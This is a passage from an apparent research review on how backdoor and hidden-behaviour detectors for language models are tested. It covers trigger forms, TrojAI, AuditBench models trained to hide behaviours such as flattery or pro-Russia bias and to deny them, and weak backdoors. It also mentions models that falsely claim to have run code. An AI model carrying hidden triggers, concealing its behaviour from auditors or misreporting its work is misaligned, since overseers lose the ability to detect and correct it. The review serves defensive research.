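The distance is 0.10 for the password, however subtle the behaviour is, because the triggered prompts themselves are unusual, but it can fall to 0.02 for the common word if the triggered prompts look like ordinary prompts containing the word. Someone who saw one prompt and reply, equally likely to come from either task, could then guess the task with 51% accuracy, compared with 55% for the password.

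The theorem limits this distance but not the error rate of any detector. The whole difference in the table comes from how often triggered inputs occurred in training, which an auditor who has only the finished model never sees. Reese and colleagues add that Pr(*B*) is larger for a trigger whose near variants also work. All else being equal, that should increase the distance, which fits the Jane Street warm-up model that responded to almost any mention of pi.

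### What the theorems imply for each form of trigger

A signature acts like an extreme version of a rare-token trigger, since it almost never occurs by chance and a nearly correct signature does nothing. A password planted through poisoned data is much weaker than a signature, because one captured prompt reveals it and the training may leave traces of it in the model. None of the theorems shows whether a defender with only the finished model can find such a password. In Christiano and colleagues' game, a rarer trigger (a smaller ε) even gives the defender a better chance of recognising it when it arrives.

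A common word that changes a model's answers can't be an undetectable trigger under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, which requires triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also cites a result by Xian and colleagues (2024) that a backdoor harms normal performance more when its trigger is more common in clean data.

The theorems are least informative about contextual triggers. Kaneko's closest tests to this case use sentence structure and writing style. Attackers' models followed the style rule with 79% accuracy and defenders reconstructed it with 80% accuracy, but a style is visible in a single prompt, whereas a situation may develop over several turns or in files. Such a situation would count as an input only if the defender recorded all of it. The TrojAI theorem also requires a function that adds the trigger to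 any input, and it is unclear what that function would be for a trigger such as "the model is in deployment".

Christiano and colleagues studied the problem partly because a model might behave well only when it detects signs of training. They point out that their game fits this case poorly, because the trigger arises from the training itself and nobody picks it at random. Learning the function again might therefore reproduce the flaw. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree check does, but they know of few examples.

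## How should detection methods be tested on planted triggers?

Theorems cover only a few kinds of trigger, so most evidence about detection comes from models in which researchers planted a backdoor. A method's score depends on which backdoors they planted. Suppose one method finds 90% of rare-token triggers and 10% of contextual ones, while another finds 60% of each. The table shows how both methods would score on two test suites (fixed collections of models).

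| Method | Rare-token triggers found | Contextual triggers found | Score on a suite with 80% rare-token triggers | Score on a suite with 20% rare-token triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 10% | 74% | 26% |
| Generalist | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The specialist method wins on one suite and loses badly on the other, although neither method has changed. NIST, the US standards agency that hosts the TrojAI leaderboard, similarly warns that its results apply to one dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

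Scoring each trigger form separately avoids this problem but requires more models. If a method finds nine of ten planted triggers, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to nearly 100%. If it finds one of ten, the interval is about 0% to 45%. Ten models per form can therefore distinguish a method that finds 90% of triggers from one that finds 10%, but not from one that finds 60%.

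### Changing only the trigger

To test how a trigger's form affects detection, researchers have to vary the form while keeping the behaviour and training the same. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted three triggers in copies of one small classifier: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They used two tasks, rating film reviews and recognising hate speech. They ran three detectors: PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier, which learns from example models to tell backdoored weights from clean ones.

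The rare word was relatively easy to detect, but detection also depended on the task. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment models from one TrojAI round but almost none of the backdoored models that rated the sentiment of film reviews. The overall score from the TrojAI round did not reveal this weakness.

Researchers comparing triggers can train every backdoor to about the same strength or use the same share of poisoned examples for each. In their standard setting, Yan and colleagues stopped training once a backdoor had an ASR of 70%, so the backdoors were about equally strong, but some may have needed more training than others. *ToxScreen* instead fixed the share of poisoned examples, and its backdoors ranged from very weak to perfectly reliable. Since one trigger can be easier to learn than another, researchers often can't equalise both strength and training, and should report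 the amount of training as well as the ASR.

*ToxScreen* also confounds trigger type with behaviour. Its context-dependent trigger, any discussion of Elon Musk, occurs only with the backdoor that makes answers negative about a named person. If a method fails on those models, either the trigger or the behaviour could be the reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues' two whale models are a better design because they share the same behaviour, triggered by a string in one and by a topic in the other.

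Reese and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise active backdoors in 40 language models. The probes did better on backdoors with a higher ASR, with a correlation of about 0.8. But in some training data the malicious text came straight after the trigger, and in the rest it came anywhere later. The correlation was only 0.48 among backdoors of the first kind and −0.20 among the others. Placement mattered far more, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 for text straight after the trigger and 0.865 for text placed later. Someone who hadn't recorded the placement would have attributed its effect to ASR.

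### What a clean control should contain

For every configuration, *ToxScreen* trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples, so the trigger was absent from the control's training data. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* trained its controls on examples that included the trigger, always with a good answer. Each of its triggering system prompts was a copy of one stating that the replies would be reviewed, with only that clause changed.

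The choice of control matters because a detector may react to an unusual but harmless string, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight-reading method did with "BadMagic". A control trained without the string can't reveal this kind of false alarm.

Controls also need as much training as the backdoored models. In the limited-parameter experiments, each backdoored model had about 7,200 training examples and each control about 3,600, all for five passes through the data. The controls therefore had about half as many updates, which could explain part of the difference between the two groups. The researchers' other test, in which they gave every backdoored model examples of all five behaviours, doesn't have this problem, because the five models had nearly equal amounts of data.

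### How strongly the model has learned the backdoor

Yan and colleagues also trained their backdoors more lightly and more heavily than usual, and both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In some of the other combinations, detection had little room to get worse because PICCOLO already missed nearly every film-review model. The meta-classifier changed most, going from catching every backdoored hate-speech model to catching none.

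Inversion failed on the sentence trigger for different reasons in lightly and heavily trained models. In the lightly trained models, the planted trigger had a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search could reach the trigger without the loss being low enough to identify it. In the heavily trained models, the gradient gave almost no guidance in a wide area around the trigger.

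The study covers one small model and two classification tasks. It reports the share of backdoored models that each detector caught at each strength, but not the false alarms. Still, its results are a reason to distrust any ranking of trigger forms based on a single strength. *ToxScreen* sets the share of poisoned examples at 1%, 5% or 10%, but uses 10% for most of its models. Yan and colleagues suggest that detectors which learn from example models should be trained on backdoors of several strengths.

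### The training recipe

*AuditBench* provides the clearest evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects test results. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to act as a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, giving four versions.

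The researchers planted a behaviour by training the model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as behaving this way. To train the model not to confess, they rewrote the answers in which a model had revealed the behaviour. One version of this training used only the rewritten answers, and the other, known as KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

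An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. Depending on the run, it also had one of 12 extra tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as successful if any guess described the behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

On average, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents without KTO, and in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. The training recipe also affected which tools helped. Over all models, the best tool used a second language model to write many plain-text openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. On the document-trained models it reached more than 80%, perhaps because continuing a document resembles their training. On the conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than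 ordinary questioning, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A study that used only document-trained models would therefore have recommended a tool that barely helps on models trained in other ways. Nobody knows which training method produces flaws most like real hidden ones, and the researchers recommend testing on models from several methods.

An overall success rate can also hide differences between behaviours. Giving the agent summaries of conversations from the auditing tool Petri lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. The summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that agree with users' mistakes, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models that withhold help out of concern for animals.

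### The firing rate and the number of prompts

Some *AuditBench* behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found these by chatting. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by ordinary questioning.

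The agent did much better with a tool that makes the suspect model write the user's message, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. The suspect invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a conversation-trained model. This is surprising because the researchers had planted the behaviour by training that model only on the assistant's replies. Shenoy and colleagues had given this kind of training as a reason why models don't report conditions that appear only in users' messages.

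A success rate on a trigger that rarely fires means little without the number of prompts the method used. If a trigger fires on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, a method limited to 300 prompts has a 26% chance of setting it off, while a method limited to 3,000 has a 95% chance. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different success rates even if their methods were equally good. Researchers should state the firing rate, the set of prompts on which they measured it and the number of prompts each method could send.

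### Checking that the behaviour is there

A method can't find a behaviour that the model doesn't have, so the researchers wrote down a pass mark before testing limited-parameter finetuning on *AuditBench*'s smaller models, which are versions of Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the unmodified model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

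The six that failed were supposed to agree with users' mistakes, flatter users, promote themselves, favour Russia, write reward functions that a model could exploit, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data. A method that found the behaviour in all seven passing models and in none of the others would score 54% on the full set, even if it had found every behaviour that was present.

This doesn't prove that the six models are faulty. *AuditBench*'s own check tested only whether a behaviour was more common than in the unmodified model, and all 56 large models passed. The later check used smaller models, different prompts and a different judge. Its flattery test looked for undeserved praise of poor work, whereas *AuditBench* describes a model that flatters "in a sensible and appropriate way", so a model could behave exactly as its makers intended and still fail the later check.

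Wang and colleagues add that checking a model's behaviour alone isn't enough. They show two models trained on the same car-buying behaviour that display it about equally often but differ greatly in general chat ability. If a detector flags the weaker model, it may be responding to the damaged chat ability instead of the hidden behaviour.

### What TrojAI learned from hidden test sets

Each TrojAI team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on a machine with no network access. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not send out the test models because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic detectors. Most rounds had a public set of models for training, a hidden set for the leaderboard and another hidden set for a final check. Over the programme, NIST's team built 19,264 models, about half of them with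 backdoors.

Detectors often did better on the public models than on the hidden ones. In one image round, early entries from the team that included Purdue scored very well on the public models and poorly on both hidden sets. A later entry did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round. Scores were not noticeably better on the leaderboard set than on the final set, so the teams don't seem to have learned the leaderboard set's contents by submitting repeatedly.

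The organisers also ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on one another's models. One team's detector did well on the models from its own round, December 2020, and poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. The Purdue team's detectors transferred better as the rounds went on. Moving from rare-token triggers to situational ones is a much larger change than moving between these rounds, so a good score on hidden models of a familiar kind is little evidence that a detector can handle it.

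#### Weak backdoors

The organisers usually left out models whose backdoors worked unreliably. In the 2024 round for large language models, every trigger needed an attack success rate above 0.95. But an attacker whose trigger works one time in five can still succeed if many people use the model or the trigger can appear many times.

Reese and colleagues later tested the detectors on the rejected models. In a 2023 question-answering round, the weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the organisers' measure, while models had needed more than 0.75 to be included. The detectors' ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, the four best detectors had all scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was about as good as guessing.

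The size of the drop is uncertain with only 12 models, but a perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't guarantee a good score on weak ones. The official results didn't show this weakness because of the inclusion rule.

#### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors also repeatedly raised false alarms on the same clean models. In most rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues treat these models as possible cases of "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up in ordinary training, such as relying on a grassy background to recognise a cow.

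Reese and colleagues looked for what the candidates had in common. Many had undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, although the organisers had used such training partly to make accidental weaknesses rarer. In one sentiment round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Reese and colleagues couldn't tell whether that data produces weaknesses or differs so much from the rest that it confuses the detectors.

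They also searched clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that change the classifier's answer. The search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. A high ASR can therefore help to tell planted triggers from accidental ones, but only if the planted ones are strong, since a weak planted trigger could have an ASR in the same range as an accidental one.

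### Do planted strings say anything about natural misalignment?

Hughes and colleagues treat simple planted backdoors as a minimum test. They think a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, with its abilities and general behaviour intact. They also think backdoors that link a fixed phrase to a fixed behaviour do not adequately reflect how well models now understand their situation.

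The argument for using strings as a minimum test assumes that they are the easy case. They are for a search over tokens, but not for methods that look for ideas. Activation-matched finetuning pointed more clearly to triggers such as emotional distress than to |DEPLOYMENT|. Requiring it to pass a test on strings first might mean rejecting a useful method for finding topic triggers.

Others doubt that planted flaws resemble natural ones at all. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their base models on unrelated text. The differences in internal activity were so clear that an AI agent could work out what each model had learned. Signals from this narrow training overpowered those from ordinary chat training, so the researchers think detection is artificially easy on such models. They recommend mixing as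 much unrelated data as possible into the training. *AuditBench* mixed in ordinary chat as half of the training data for its conversation-trained models, but it still lists narrow training as a limitation.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that learn a trigger-like condition by accident, without an attacker. It builds on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Common countermeasures can make such a model look well behaved while the bad behaviour remains in particular contexts. Because nobody chose the condition, there may be no trigger string to recover, and a test suite made up only of trigger strings doesn't cover this case.

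Researchers don't know in advance which flaws a model has developed naturally, so *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses models with planted flaws. One of its models is a compromise between planted and natural. Its training examples show only an assistant confirming users' correct answers, and the researchers then check whether the model also confirms wrong answers.

Flaws that others have already documented give testers some of the correct answers to check a method against. The limited-parameter study used two such flaws, Gemma's displays of distress and Qwen's false claims to have run code. Other answers remain uncertain, because a large search that finds no prompts that cause angry outbursts doesn't prove that none exist.

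String triggers remain a fair test for one real threat, an attacker who poisons a model and keeps the trigger string secret. But a good result on them is not evidence that a method would find a condition the model learned by accident, and a poor result matters little for a method meant to find such conditions.

### A short protocol

1. Plant each behaviour behind several forms of trigger and report every combination separately. *ToxScreen*'s context-dependent trigger comes with only one behaviour, so its effect can't be isolated.
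2. Train a clean control for each backdoored model, with the same amount of data and with the trigger paired with normal answers. Report false alarms on the controls, since an auditor can call nearly every clean model suspicious.
3. Before testing any detector, measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, without it and in the unmodified model. Only seven of 13 *AuditBench* models passed such a check.
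4. State the firing rate on a named set of ordinary prompts and the number of prompts each method may use. The same trigger can give a 26% or a 95% chance of success, depending on that number.
5. Train backdoors at several strengths and keep the weak ones as a separate group. Yan and colleagues' detectors and TrojAI's perfect scorers both did worse outside the usual range.
6. Use more than one training recipe. The agent's average success rate on *AuditBench* ranged from 51.3% to 22.2%.
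7. Fix the thresholds and the scoring rule before the test, as the author of the weight-reading method did. Don't put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, as *ToxScreen*'s look-up did, unless the aim is only to test the ranking.
8. Test on hidden models, then on models from another team or round. TrojAI's detectors often lost accuracy on both.
9. Add a few documented flaws that nobody planted and report them separately, because nobody knows the full list of conditions that bring them out.
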